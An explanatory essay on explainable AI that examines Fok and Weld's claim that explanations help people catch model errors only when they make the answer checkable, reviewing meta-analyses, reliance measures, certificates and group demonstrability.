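# Do explanations help people catch AI errors only when they let people check the answer?

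## How explanations are supposed to help people catch a model's mistakes

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them. Some of this work is meant for engineers who want to know why a model fails so that they can repair it. Much of the rest is meant for people who can use a model's answer to make a decision, such as a doctor reading a scan, a loan officer reviewing an application, or a moderator judging whether a comment is abusive. Even a very good model is sometimes wrong, and part of their job is to notice when it is.

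*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes AI-assisted decisions in two steps. A model takes one case and recommends an answer, possibly with an explanation. A person then makes the final decision using the case, the recommendation and any explanation. Success means better decisions, which researchers measure by accuracy, error rate or speed. Explanations can make people more confident and satisfied without improving their decisions, so those feelings are not measures of success.

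The hope is that an explanation that clashes with the model's recommendation will make a person suspicious, so that she trusts the model in some cases and overrules it in others. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) describe it in roughly this way in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

"Explanation" here covers anything that appears alongside the model's answer to help a person judge that answer. The main kinds look quite different from one another:

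- A feature attribution marks how much each part of the input influenced the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that a model labels positive, with highlights on the passages that weighed most. The review opens with delight at the special effects and ends in disappointment, so the label is wrong. For a loan application the attribution would be a list of weights, so much for income and so much for existing debt.
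- Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one. A model that names the bird in a photograph might show a few labelled photographs of the same species. A close relative, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would have flipped the answer, such as the income at which the model would have approved a loan it refused.
- Written reasoning is prose that argues for the answer, the sort of thing language models produce on request: this defendant is unlikely to reoffend because he is 45, has a job and has no earlier convictions.
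- Quoted evidence is a passage from a source. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, a model answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopaedia article that gives his birthplace.
- A worked solution shows the steps. Asked whether a maze has a way through, a model answers yes and draws the path.

Most of the experiments that Fok and Weld collected tested feature attributions.

### Overreliance, underreliance and blind trust

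Suppose a person has to sort 100 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. She gets 70 right on her own, and a model gets 80 right. When she sees the model's answers, she may accept a wrong one, which is called overreliance, or reject a right one, which is called underreliance. If she and the model together get more than 80 right, they do better than either would alone, which is called complementary performance.

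The invented figures below show how these quantities move. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one.

| What the reader sees or does | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Reviews sorted correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone (answers that happen to match the model's) | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Sees the model's answers only | 64 | 12 | 72 |
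| Also sees explanations that win her trust | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Also sees explanations that expose errors | 76 | 6 | 90 |

Accuracy rises from 72 in the second row to 78 in the third, but the reader also lets through 18 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 12. She does better only because she disagrees less often with a model that is more accurate than she is. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this and report that the explanations worked.

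In general, let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *m* the model's. If she adopts the model's answer on a randomly chosen share *t* of cases and uses her own judgement on the rest, her expected accuracy is (1 − *t*)*h* + *tm*. This rises with *t* when *m* is larger than *h*, even if she has no ability to tell good answers from bad, and falls with *t* when *m* is smaller. The second and third rows use *t* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.8.

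A rise in accuracy doesn't show that people caught the model's errors if the model was more accurate than they were, as it was in much of the literature. Fok and Weld point to a group of studies in which people given explanations did better than people who worked alone or saw only the model's recommendations. In every one of these studies, the model clearly outperformed the people, and the team never outperformed the model. Blind trust in the model would produce the same pattern. The more recent *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports direct evidence of something close to blind trust. In its experiment, explanations written by a language model raised people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, with no meaningful gain in accuracy.

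Complementary performance is a harder test, because the formula above can never exceed the larger of *h* and *m*. To be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, a person in a two-option task has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Even then, the explanation may not be the cause, since people sometimes manage this when they see only the model's answers. A convincing experiment therefore needs a comparison group that sees those answers without explanations.

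*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition of overreliance. People answer first, then see the advice, and they overrely only if they abandon a right answer for a wrong one. When the person and the model agree from the start, it's impossible to tell whether the person relied on the model. In the third row of the table, the reader accepts 18 wrong answers, but she would have given 10 of them without the advice, so the advice misled her on the other 8. Studies that use the looser definition attribute all 18 to the model's influence.

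### Grading the outcome or grading the strategy

The usual definition counts accepting a model's answer as appropriate if the answer turns out to be right and inappropriate if it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They object that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known, and that identical behaviour can count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in another. For example, suppose a model predicts that two loan applicants with identical files will both repay, but one repays and the other defaults. Trusting the model was then appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second, although the loan officer had no way to tell them apart.

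They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person accepts the model's answer in cases where the model should be expected to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. In their example, a person has been right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and goes with the model, but this is the one case in 100,000 that the model gets wrong. Her reliance was inappropriate if graded by outcome but sensible if graded by strategy, and grading by strategy surely describes it better.

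Someone who knows only her own and the model's overall track records should always defer to whichever has the better one, and a team that works this way will never beat its better member. To do better, she needs more specific information about when the model is reliable. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it makes snow too dark. Similarly, a person who knows that a model almost never raises a false alarm can accept its alarms and concentrate on checking the cases it doesn't flag. An explanation is another source of information for deciding when to rely on the model, but Fok and Weld think it seldom adds much to the others.

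Fok and Weld also show that good reliance doesn't guarantee good results. In their example, Avery and Blake label images with 1,000 possible labels. Avery is 80% accurate alone, Blake 50%, and the model only 10%, but its explanations let both people tell without error when it is right. Both accept its answer in those cases and work out the rest for themselves. Avery ends up at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. By the outcome-graded standard, their reliance is equally close to perfect. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should mostly look at overall performance.

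Grading people on their strategy rather than on outcomes doesn't show whether they catch errors. Someone who always defers to a model that is right 99.999% of the time has an excellent strategy but catches none of its errors. Luck can make outcome grading unfair to one loan officer, but it mostly averages out when two groups judge the same few hundred cases. Rates of overreliance and underreliance are still informative at that scale, provided that researchers report both, because someone who rejects everything the model suggests has no overreliance.

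### What the pooled experiments found

For years, individual experiments on whether explanations help have had disappointing results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) found that people could tell to some degree when a model was wrong, but that explanations made no significant difference to this ability. A meta-analysis combines many such experiments, usually by converting each result into a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

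The best known meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers human-AI teams in general. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper had to report how people did alone, how the model did alone and how the two did together. On average, teams did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the person or the model was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so they fell short of complementary performance.

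In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no visible difference to how far teams of a person and a model fell short of the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was an effect size of 0.25 when people received an explanation (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.43, from 142 effect sizes) and 0.21 when they did not (0.01 to 0.41, from 228). It did matter who was better at the task. Teams beat the better party by 0.46 when that was the person and fell short by 0.54 when it was the model. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a research group that used the same interface on several tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, less than if they had accepted all its answers. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people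 who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the model.

The data do not support their suggestion that researchers may wish to spend less effort on explanations. The comparison is between experiments with explanations and separate experiments without them, which used different tasks, models and participants. It also records only whether an explanation was present, so a path drawn through a maze and a bar chart of feature weights count as the same treatment. If only one kind of explanation worked, the average could easily hide it.

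Two other meta-analyses address the question more directly, because they compare people who saw a model's answers with people who saw the same kind of answers plus explanations. Schemmer and colleagues covered only nine articles. They found that explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which is compatible with mild harm as well as modest benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included 27 articles and 7,706 participants for this comparison, and found a gain of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If one standard deviation were ten percentage points, that gain would be less than one point.

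Even this gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for flaws in its design and reporting, and the effect was larger in the more flawed studies, at 0.28 for those at high risk of bias and 0.05 for those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. People with both the model and an explanation outperformed unaided people by 0.52, but most of that evidently comes from the model's answers.

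Haag also compared three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions added 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences were within chance. Haag takes this to mean that the kind of explanation matters less than how well it fits the task. However, Haag included only studies that tested at least one of those three kinds, and had no separate categories for written reasoning, quoted evidence or worked solutions, so the near-zero average is very little evidence about them.

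The newest synthesis covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, screen and code the studies, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, human-AI teams did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the model alone, teams scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the model. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002), but people can also achieve such gains by blindly trusting a strong model. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and do not claim that the explanations caused the difference.

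On average, people do almost no better with a model's answer and an explanation than with the answer alone. Yet in a handful of experiments, on tasks including mazes and trivia questions, people given explanations did better than either people or the model alone. Researchers have offered four accounts of why explanations help in some cases and not others. Fok and Weld hold that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. A second account is that people tend to skim explanations, and catch more errors when something makes them think before they accept the answer. A third, which *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) sets out in terms of decision theory, is that an explanation is worth what it adds to the knowledge a person already has from the case and the recommendation. The fourth is that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person predict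 what the model will output, a property called simulatability, because someone who can predict a model's behaviour will also know where it tends to fail.

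## What it means to check an answer against the input or the world

Fok and Weld use "verification" to mean determining whether a candidate answer is correct. Taken literally, that includes redoing the whole task and comparing the results, in which case the explanation contributes nothing. A narrower definition fits their argument better. Checking an answer means comparing it with the input or a trusted source to find out whether it is correct, without assuming the model is right. An explanation is verifiable to the degree that it makes checking easier for a given person on a given task.

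What a person has to check depends on exactly what the model claims. A model could draw the same path through a maze to support the claim that the maze has a way through or the claim that this path is the shortest, but the path proves only the first claim.

She also needs something to compare the claim with. For a maze, the input is enough because it shows all the walls. For Einstein's birthplace, she needs a source, and the comparison is only as reliable as that source. Sometimes a person can check the world directly. If a model's output is that a valve is shut, an engineer can look at the valve. If a model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, the lender may have to wait years to find out, which is too late to help with the decision.

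The comparison also requires knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a path through a maze can't cross a wall can't check the path, however clearly it stands out. Fok and Weld cite a medical example from Chacha Chen and colleagues. To judge a model's diagnosis of prostate cancer from a scan, a person has to know where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour.

Finally, checking takes time, which should be compared with the time needed to solve the task alone. Suppose solving takes time *c*, checking takes time *v*, the check is always correct, and the model is right on a share *p* of cases. A person who checks first, and solves the task herself only when the check fails, spends *v* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is less than *c* only if *v* is less than *pc*. For a maze that takes a minute to solve and ten seconds to check, the average is 22 seconds if the model is right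 80% of the time. If the model is right 10% of the time, the average is 64 seconds, so she would save time by ignoring the model, although checking its answers would still make her more accurate.

### Certificates

Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to a certificate, a term from the theory of how hard problems are for computers. Their example is graph colouring. A graph is a set of dots, some joined by lines, and the problem is to decide whether the dots can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Twenty dots have 3²⁰ possible colourings, or about 3.5 billion. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but with every known method the work can grow exponentially with the number of dots. But anyone can check a finished colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of each line, which takes 40 comparisons for a graph with 40 lines.

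Graph colouring belongs to NP, a class of yes-or-no problems. Whenever the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For graph colouring, the certificate is the colouring itself. Graph colouring is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In a maze, the drawn path serves as the certificate. Finding a path may mean exploring many dead ends, but checking it takes only one step for each square along the way.

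Programmers use the same idea to guard against bugs. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that a program for a complex task should return a "witness" with every output, which the user or a second, much simpler program can check. The user should easily see why the witness proves the answer, as almost everyone can with a drawn path. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checking procedure is not enough if she can't. She needn't understand how the program found the answer or why a witness always exists.

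The analogy with NP is loose, however, because complexity theory doesn't measure people's time and attention, which are what matter here. A computer can easily solve a maze by spreading out from the entrance and visiting each square once. People search slowly, so a drawn path helps them. A computer can also easily check a certificate with 10,000 lines to compare, but the certificate is useless to a person with a minute to spare.

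Many of the decisions that researchers have studied cannot have a certificate, because the input does not determine the answer. A graph alone determines whether three colours are enough to colour it, but a defendant's file does not determine whether he will reoffend, partly because chance plays a role.

### Checks that can only confirm or only refute

Fok and Weld point out that even in a maze, the check is one-sided. If the model says there is a way through, a legal path confirms its answer, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't refute it. There may still be a legal path elsewhere, so the person has to solve the maze herself to find out.

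Certificates for NP problems have the same limitation, since they are guaranteed to exist only when the answer is yes. One failed colouring doesn't rule out the billions of others, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every graph that three colours can't colour. With only two colours, both answers have a simple witness, which is why McConnell and colleagues use this problem as their first example. The witness is a colouring if two colours are enough, and a closed loop with an odd number of dots if they aren't. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, so an odd number of dots would leave two neighbours with the same colour.

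A maze can also have a witness for the answer "no". McConnell and colleagues describe a way of labelling the separate parts of a graph so that a checker can confirm that no line runs between parts with different labels. In a maze, this would mean shading every square that can be reached from the entrance. A person could then follow the edge of the shaded area. If there is a wall all the way along it and the exit lies outside, there is no way through. A different explanation can therefore let people check both "yes" and "no" answers, without any change to the task or the model.

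Other checks can refute an answer but not confirm it. Casting out nines, an old check for multiplication, adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit remains. For 23 × 14, the factors both become 5, their product is 25, and 2 + 5 = 7. The digits of the right answer, 322, also add up to 7. The wrong answer 332 fails because it gives 8, but 232, which is also wrong, gives 7 and passes.

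An answer that fails a check may also still be right. In software, as McConnell and colleagues note, the fault may lie only in the witness, but the user should still reject the output as untrusted. That is reasonable for a programmer looking for bugs, but a doctor still has to decide about the patient. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights an artefact outside the lung. This is a reason for concern, but the patient may still have cancer.

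### Why the same explanation can work for one task and not another

Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a spectrum. It runs from tasks whose outcome has nothing to do with the available information, where no explanation could help, to problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check. Where a case falls between these depends on the task, the explanation, the person and the interface. For example, a path drawn in faint grey is harder to follow than one in red.

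In one thought experiment, Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which the model draws only 90% of the path to the exit. The drawing doesn't prove that the path works, because the last stretch could be blocked. But if the route has ten forks and the drawing covers nine, the person has only one left to explore. Fok and Weld argue that this may save enough effort for the person and the model to do better together than either would alone. An explanation can therefore help without proving the answer, as long as it makes checking easy enough that people will do it.

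In another of their variations, the maze has three exits and the question is which has the shortest route from the start. The model names an exit and draws a path to it. The person can confirm that the path is legal and count its steps, but she learns nothing about the other two exits. To compare them, she has to find the routes herself, which is most of the task. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation won't produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. They offer both predictions as hypotheses and report no test of them.

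The prediction about three paths is less secure than it looks. The person can see that each path is legal and which of the three is shortest, but she has to trust the model that each is the shortest route to its own exit. If the model has drawn a 40-step path to an exit that is really 25 steps away, she will find nothing wrong with the three drawings, even though the answer is wrong.

A program could fully prove that the recommended exit is the closest. McConnell and colleagues list shortest paths among the problems for which programmers know how to produce witnesses. For a maze, one could number every square, starting with 0 at the start, so that the numbers on squares joined by an open passage never differ by more than one. No route can then reach an exit in fewer steps than its number. The recommended exit is the closest if its number is 31, a 31-step path leads to it, and the other exits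 have higher numbers. But a 20-by-20 maze has 400 numbers to compare, and most people would probably rather solve the maze themselves than check them all. Three drawn paths prove less but are far easier to use, and may well be the better explanation for a person.

The film review and the Einstein question both come with highlighted text as the explanation, but how well that text lets a reader check the answer depends on the task. Einstein's birthplace is a single fact, so a reader can confirm that he was born in Ulm from one sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia, without seeing anything else. If the model had answered Munich and highlighted the sentence about his family's move there in 1880, the reader would notice that the sentence doesn't mention his birth.

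The claim that a review is positive is about the whole text. Both positive and negative reviews can praise the special effects, so if the model highlights only that praise, the reader has to check the rest of the review and ends up doing the task herself. If a review ends with an explicit verdict, such as "I recommend it to everyone", highlighting that sentence could be enough for her to check the answer. Some answers can therefore be easier to verify than others, even within the same task.

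Whether an explanation lets someone check the answer also depends on what that person knows. If the passage about Einstein is in German, it is conclusive for someone who reads German but of little use to someone who doesn't. An experiment can show that an explanation was verifiable for its participants, but the result may not apply to people who know more or less than they did.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and persuasion

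Much research on explainable AI has aimed at faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the model's answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation.

Suppose a model guesses from the general look of a maze that there is a way through, and a separate program then finds a path and draws it. The path proves the answer is right, even though it has nothing to do with how the model reached it. Fok and Weld make this point with a human parallel, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People often solve a problem by fast intuition and work out a justification afterwards. Someone else may still be able to use that justification to check the answer, even though it doesn't describe how the answer was found.

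The reverse case is a model that multiplies thousands of features by weights and adds up the results. A complete list of the weights is a perfectly faithful explanation. A person could in principle redo the sum, but that would show only that the model had added correctly, not whether the borrower will repay.

An explanation from a language model can help a reader check an answer even if it doesn't describe how the model produced that answer. If the model quotes a sentence from a reliable source and the sentence really is there, the reader can check the answer against it. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the common complaint that these models' explanations don't accurately reflect the mechanical process underlying their output, which is a serious problem for an engineer who wants to know why a model fails.

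Designers can easily confuse showing why a system gave an answer with helping people check that answer. Microsoft's design guidance page *Verification-focused explanations* draws on Fok and Weld's idea and uses a maze path as an example. It says these explanations make clear why the system did what it did by providing evidence that helps people verify the output. A path through a maze provides such evidence, but it may not show why the system chose that path. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the people who will use the system.

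Faithfulness may still matter over a longer period. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations could help someone learn what a model is good at, which is close to the idea that explanations help by letting people predict what a model will do.

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to its reader. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend because he is 45, has a job and has no earlier convictions. A judge can confirm all three facts in his file, but that checks only the reasons, not the answer, because men with jobs and clean records sometimes reoffend. She can easily mistake this for checking the answer, since looking up the facts takes effort and feels like checking.

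Persuasiveness is how much an explanation raises the chance that a person will accept the answer. A legal path through a maze is rightly persuasive. But an explanation that only persuades, like the ones that gained the hotel-review reader's trust, also raises that chance when the answer is wrong. A verifiable explanation leads people to accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Demonstrability in human groups

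Psychologists met a similar question decades earlier, when they asked why groups solve some problems so much better than others. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos introduced the term "demonstrability" in 1980 for the property that lets a group member show the others that her answer is correct. Fok and Weld equate it with verification and set out its four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics in which to state the problem and its solution.
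2. The system contains enough information for a solution.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member who has the solution has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

Laughlin and Adamopoulos placed tasks on a continuum from intellective to judgmental. Intellective tasks have a demonstrably correct answer, such as a Sudoku or the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Judgmental tasks call for evaluative or aesthetic judgements and have no such answer. A group succeeds at an intellective task by finding the right answer and at a judgmental task by reaching a consensus.

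As Fok and Weld recount, Laughlin and Alan Ellis found in 1986 that on intellective tasks a group needed only one member who had the correct answer and could demonstrate it. When an answer was less demonstrable, more members had to hold it before the group would adopt it. Laughlin (2011) later wrote in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* that the wider research had established that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals.

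A group can do much better or worse than its average member, depending on whether its members can recognise a right answer. Suppose five people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem. If the others can recognise a right answer, the group succeeds whenever at least one person solves it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If they can't, and the correct answer needs a majority of three, the probability is only 16%.

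Fok and Weld classify predicting reoffending and evaluating loan applications as judgmental tasks. The label is a little awkward, because whether a borrower repays is a matter of fact, not taste. These tasks fail the second condition because people don't have enough information when they make the decision. Identifying a bird in a photograph can fail the third condition instead, when the photograph contains everything an expert needs but a beginner can't recognise the right answer.

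Fok and Weld acknowledge that a person working with a model also differs from a human group. The person normally has the final say, and there are usually only two parties. People in a group explain things to one another in conversation, so a member with the right answer can try a different argument when her first one fails. Most of the systems in their review gave one fixed explanation, such as a highlighted sentence, and couldn't respond to an objection.

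### How much a check is worth

When one correct member is enough, a group of two fails only if both members are wrong. The same calculation applies to a person and a model if the person can check perfectly. Let *p* be the model's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy alone. She accepts the model's answer when it is right and solves the task herself when it is wrong, so their accuracy together is

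*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

Fok and Weld get their figures of 82% for Avery and 55% for Blake this way, with a model that is right only 10% of the time. The combined accuracy of the person and the model is higher than either's alone, unless one of them is always right or always wrong. If both are 80% accurate, together they reach 96%.

Fok and Weld stop at the perfect check. Allowing for mistakes takes only elementary probability, though the extension that follows is not in their paper. Suppose the person accepts right answers at rate *s* and wrong ones at rate *f*, and solves the task herself whenever she rejects an answer. Accuracy is then

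*p*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*h*,

which simplifies to

*h* + *p*(1 − *h*)*s* − (1 − *p*)*hf*.

Her accuracy on her own is *h*. It rises when she accepts a right answer to a problem she would have got wrong, and falls when she accepts a wrong answer to one she would have got right. If *s* and *f* are equal, her acceptance doesn't depend on whether the model is right, and her accuracy falls between *h* and *p*, as it does with blind trust.

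When the person and the model are both 80% accurate, the formula becomes 0.8 + 0.16(*s* − *f*), so the result depends only on the gap between the two rates. The table gives the results for 100 tasks.

| How the person decides | Right answers accepted (*s*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | Tasks she must solve herself | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80% |
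| Finds every explanation convincing | 95% | 95% | 5 | 80% |
| Can confirm half of the right answers | 50% | 0% | 60 | 88% |
| Can refute half of the wrong answers | 100% | 50% | 10 | 88% |
| Checks perfectly | 100% | 0% | 20 | 96% |

The two one-sided checks give the same accuracy but require very different amounts of work. If the person can only confirm answers, she has to solve 60 tasks herself: the 20 that the model got wrong and the 40 that it got right without convincing evidence. If she can only refute answers, she solves only the 10 tasks in which she found an error. An experiment that recorded accuracy but not time would not show this difference.

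Good checking matters most when the model is worse than the person. The formula gives Avery an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.02*s* − 0.72*f*. Even if she accepts every right answer, accepting more than about 3% of the wrong ones puts her below the 80% she gets alone. Blake, who is less accurate, can accept up to 11% of them before he would do better without the model. A model that is usually wrong helps both of them if they check perfectly, but it can easily do harm if their checking is even slightly imperfect.

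The formulas assume that a person who rejects an answer must solve the task from scratch. In a two-option task, proving the model wrong also reveals the right answer, so the formulas underestimate how well the person does. In a maze, seeing that a path is illegal doesn't reveal the correct path, so the assumption is reasonable.

They also assume independence, meaning that the person is no worse on the tasks that the model gets wrong, or on those where her check fails, than on the rest. Fok and Weld's perfect-check calculation also makes the first of these assumptions. In practice, the same tasks can be hard for both the person and the model, as with a blurred photograph. Suppose that each is 80% accurate overall, but that she solves only 40% of the tasks that the model gets wrong. A perfect check then raises their combined accuracy to 88%, instead of the 96% expected under independence. If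 she failed on all the tasks that the model gets wrong, she still couldn't correct any of its errors after identifying them.

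## The argument that only checkable explanations help

A good check can be worth a lot, but that leaves open whether explanations can help in other ways. Fok and Weld argue that they can't, at least when a person uses a model's advice to decide one case at a time. They don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. To do better than both herself and the model, a person has to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, case by case.
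2. An explanation can help her do this only by making the answer cheaper to check.
3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which seldom makes the answer cheaper to check.
4. The experiments fit: explanations have produced complementary performance where they let people check the answer, and not elsewhere.

Only the last premise is about the experimental record as a whole. It depends on what the experiments measured and how Fok and Weld sorted them.

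### Necessity, degree and sufficiency

In their abstract, Fok and Weld write that explanations are "only useful to the extent that" they let a person verify the answer. "Only" makes checkability necessary, so an explanation that doesn't help people check the answer doesn't help them decide. The rest of the phrase adds that an explanation helps more when it makes checking easier. Later in the paper they make only the second claim, that the more easily an explanation lets people verify an answer, the more likely it is to produce complementary performance.

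They don't claim that being checkable is enough to make an explanation helpful. They also mention other influences, such as how mentally demanding the task is and how willing a person is to think hard (psychologists call this need for cognition). For example, drawing the path through a maze won't help someone who isn't willing to follow it.

A single sound experiment in which an uncheckable explanation produced complementary performance would refute the claim that explanations must be checkable to help. Testing the graded claim requires comparing explanations of the same answers that take different amounts of effort to check. One checkable explanation that fails to help refutes neither claim, although a long run of such failures would make the graded claim hard to believe.

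### Beating the model without judging its answers

The first premise is too strong. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of cases right. The person is always right on half of the cases and right 60% of the time on the other half, while the model's errors are split evenly between the two halves. If she can tell which half a case is in, she can answer the first half herself and copy the model's answers on the second. Her accuracy is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%, and she doesn't have to judge whether any particular answer from the model is right.

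Fok and Weld allow for this when they describe photographers who override automatic exposure in snow. The argument can still rest on the weaker premise that the person using the model has to know, in each case, whether she or the model is more likely to be right. But she could learn from explanations over time where the model tends to fail, which is the idea behind simulatability. The argument for checkability is therefore safest when applied to a single decision, where she has no chance to learn from earlier cases.

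The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is harder to state precisely. The highlighted artefact outside the lung, for example, gives a doctor a reason to doubt the model without settling the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that explanations have sometimes produced complementary performance by revealing errors, particularly egregious ones. They give two reasons why this is rare. Models often get an answer wrong for a reason that seems sensible, such as a film review's early praise for the special effects, so the person doesn't become suspicious. Models can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead a person to reject a right answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the case herself and saves no time.

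If we accept these cases, whether the second premise is true depends on what "checking" means. If it includes noticing any clue to whether the answer is right, the premise is close to true by definition, because an explanation without such clues can't help anyone sort right answers from wrong ones. But if checking means establishing whether the answer is right, the premise is false, because the doctor's suspicion can be useful without proving the answer wrong.

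The best reply is to focus on how long checking takes, which researchers can measure. They could time how long one group takes to reach a reliable verdict on answers with the help of the explanations, and how long a second group takes to solve the same cases unaided. If the first group needs ten seconds and the second needs a minute, the explanations make checking quick. The graded claim then makes a testable prediction, that people who are not told to check will catch more errors with the explanations that saved more time. Fok and Weld report no such measurement and rely on their own judgement of which explanations are checkable.

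### The 29 rows

Fok and Weld support their reading of the experiments with a table of 29 rows, each for one task in one study. For each row they judge whether the explanation let people check the answer and whether the person and the model together did better than either alone. Both answers are no in 21 rows and yes in 5. The other 3 rows are ambiguous, so the two answers never clearly differ.

Such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. If someone assigned five "checkable" labels at random among the 26 unambiguous rows, the chance of picking exactly the five successes would be 1 in 65,780. This calculation assumes that the rows are independent, which two tasks from the same study are not, but the true probability would still be small. Either the pattern is real or it comes from how Fok and Weld chose and judged the rows.

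The 21 negative rows fit the claim that explanations fail when people can't check the answer, but they support it less than 21 results might seem to, because they would fit almost any account on which explanations usually fail. This account differs from its rivals in claiming that the exceptions are checkable, and there are only five exceptions.

### What the five successes measured

To show that an explanation caused complementary performance, an experiment must compare the model's answers with and without explanations, and must also compare the person and model together against each of them alone.

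One of the five successes is the maze study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which the explanation was a path drawn through the maze. The other four used trivia, exam questions or questions about a text.

#### Evidence from Wikipedia

The most informative of these four is *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020). The questions were ones that people had typed into Google, and the model answered each by finding a passage in Wikipedia and taking a short answer from it. The study had 525 crowd workers, 75 for each of seven versions of the task. Each worker saw or heard 40 of the model's answers, half of them wrong, and accepted or rejected each one. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for rejecting an answer.

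Workers who heard only the answers judged 57.2% of them correctly, not much better than guessing. The figure rose to 68.1% when the voice also gave the model's confidence, adjusted to match how often the model was right, and to 75.6% when it added the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer. Workers who heard the sentence also heard the confidence score, so the last gain came from the evidence and its source. Adding the sentence lowered the share of wrong answers that workers accepted from 40% to 34%. Since half the answers were right, these figures imply that workers also accepted more of the right ones, about 85% instead of 76%, so the explanation didn't just make them more trusting or more suspicious overall.

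In a second comparison, which bears directly on the graded claim, some workers read a passage of several sentences and others heard it read aloud. The readers judged 77.6% of answers correctly and the listeners 70.4%. Readers typically took 16 seconds per question and listeners 45, and nearly two thirds of the listeners complained that the responses were too long. Listeners did better with the single sentence than with the passage, even though the passage included that sentence. A perfect reasoner should do at least as well with more text, so the most likely reason is that the passage took more effort to use, as Fok and Weld would predict.

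However, the experiment doesn't show complementary performance, because nobody answered the questions without the model, and people who rejected an answer didn't have to supply a better one. The model got 20 of the 40 answers right, so someone who accepted everything would also accept 20 wrong ones. Someone who read the passages would accept about 17 right answers and 6 wrong ones. That person avoids many more errors, but can't get more right answers than the model did.

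González and colleagues also removed questions that would have made checking harder. For example, they dropped cases in which the answer was right but the passage was irrelevant. In one, the model correctly named the actor who plays Oscar in *The Office* but quoted a sentence that says only that he is a Cuban-American actor and comedian. Fok and Weld expect people to reject right answers in such cases. The model produced them less often than other errors, so removing them may have changed the results only slightly, but people would encounter them in ordinary use.

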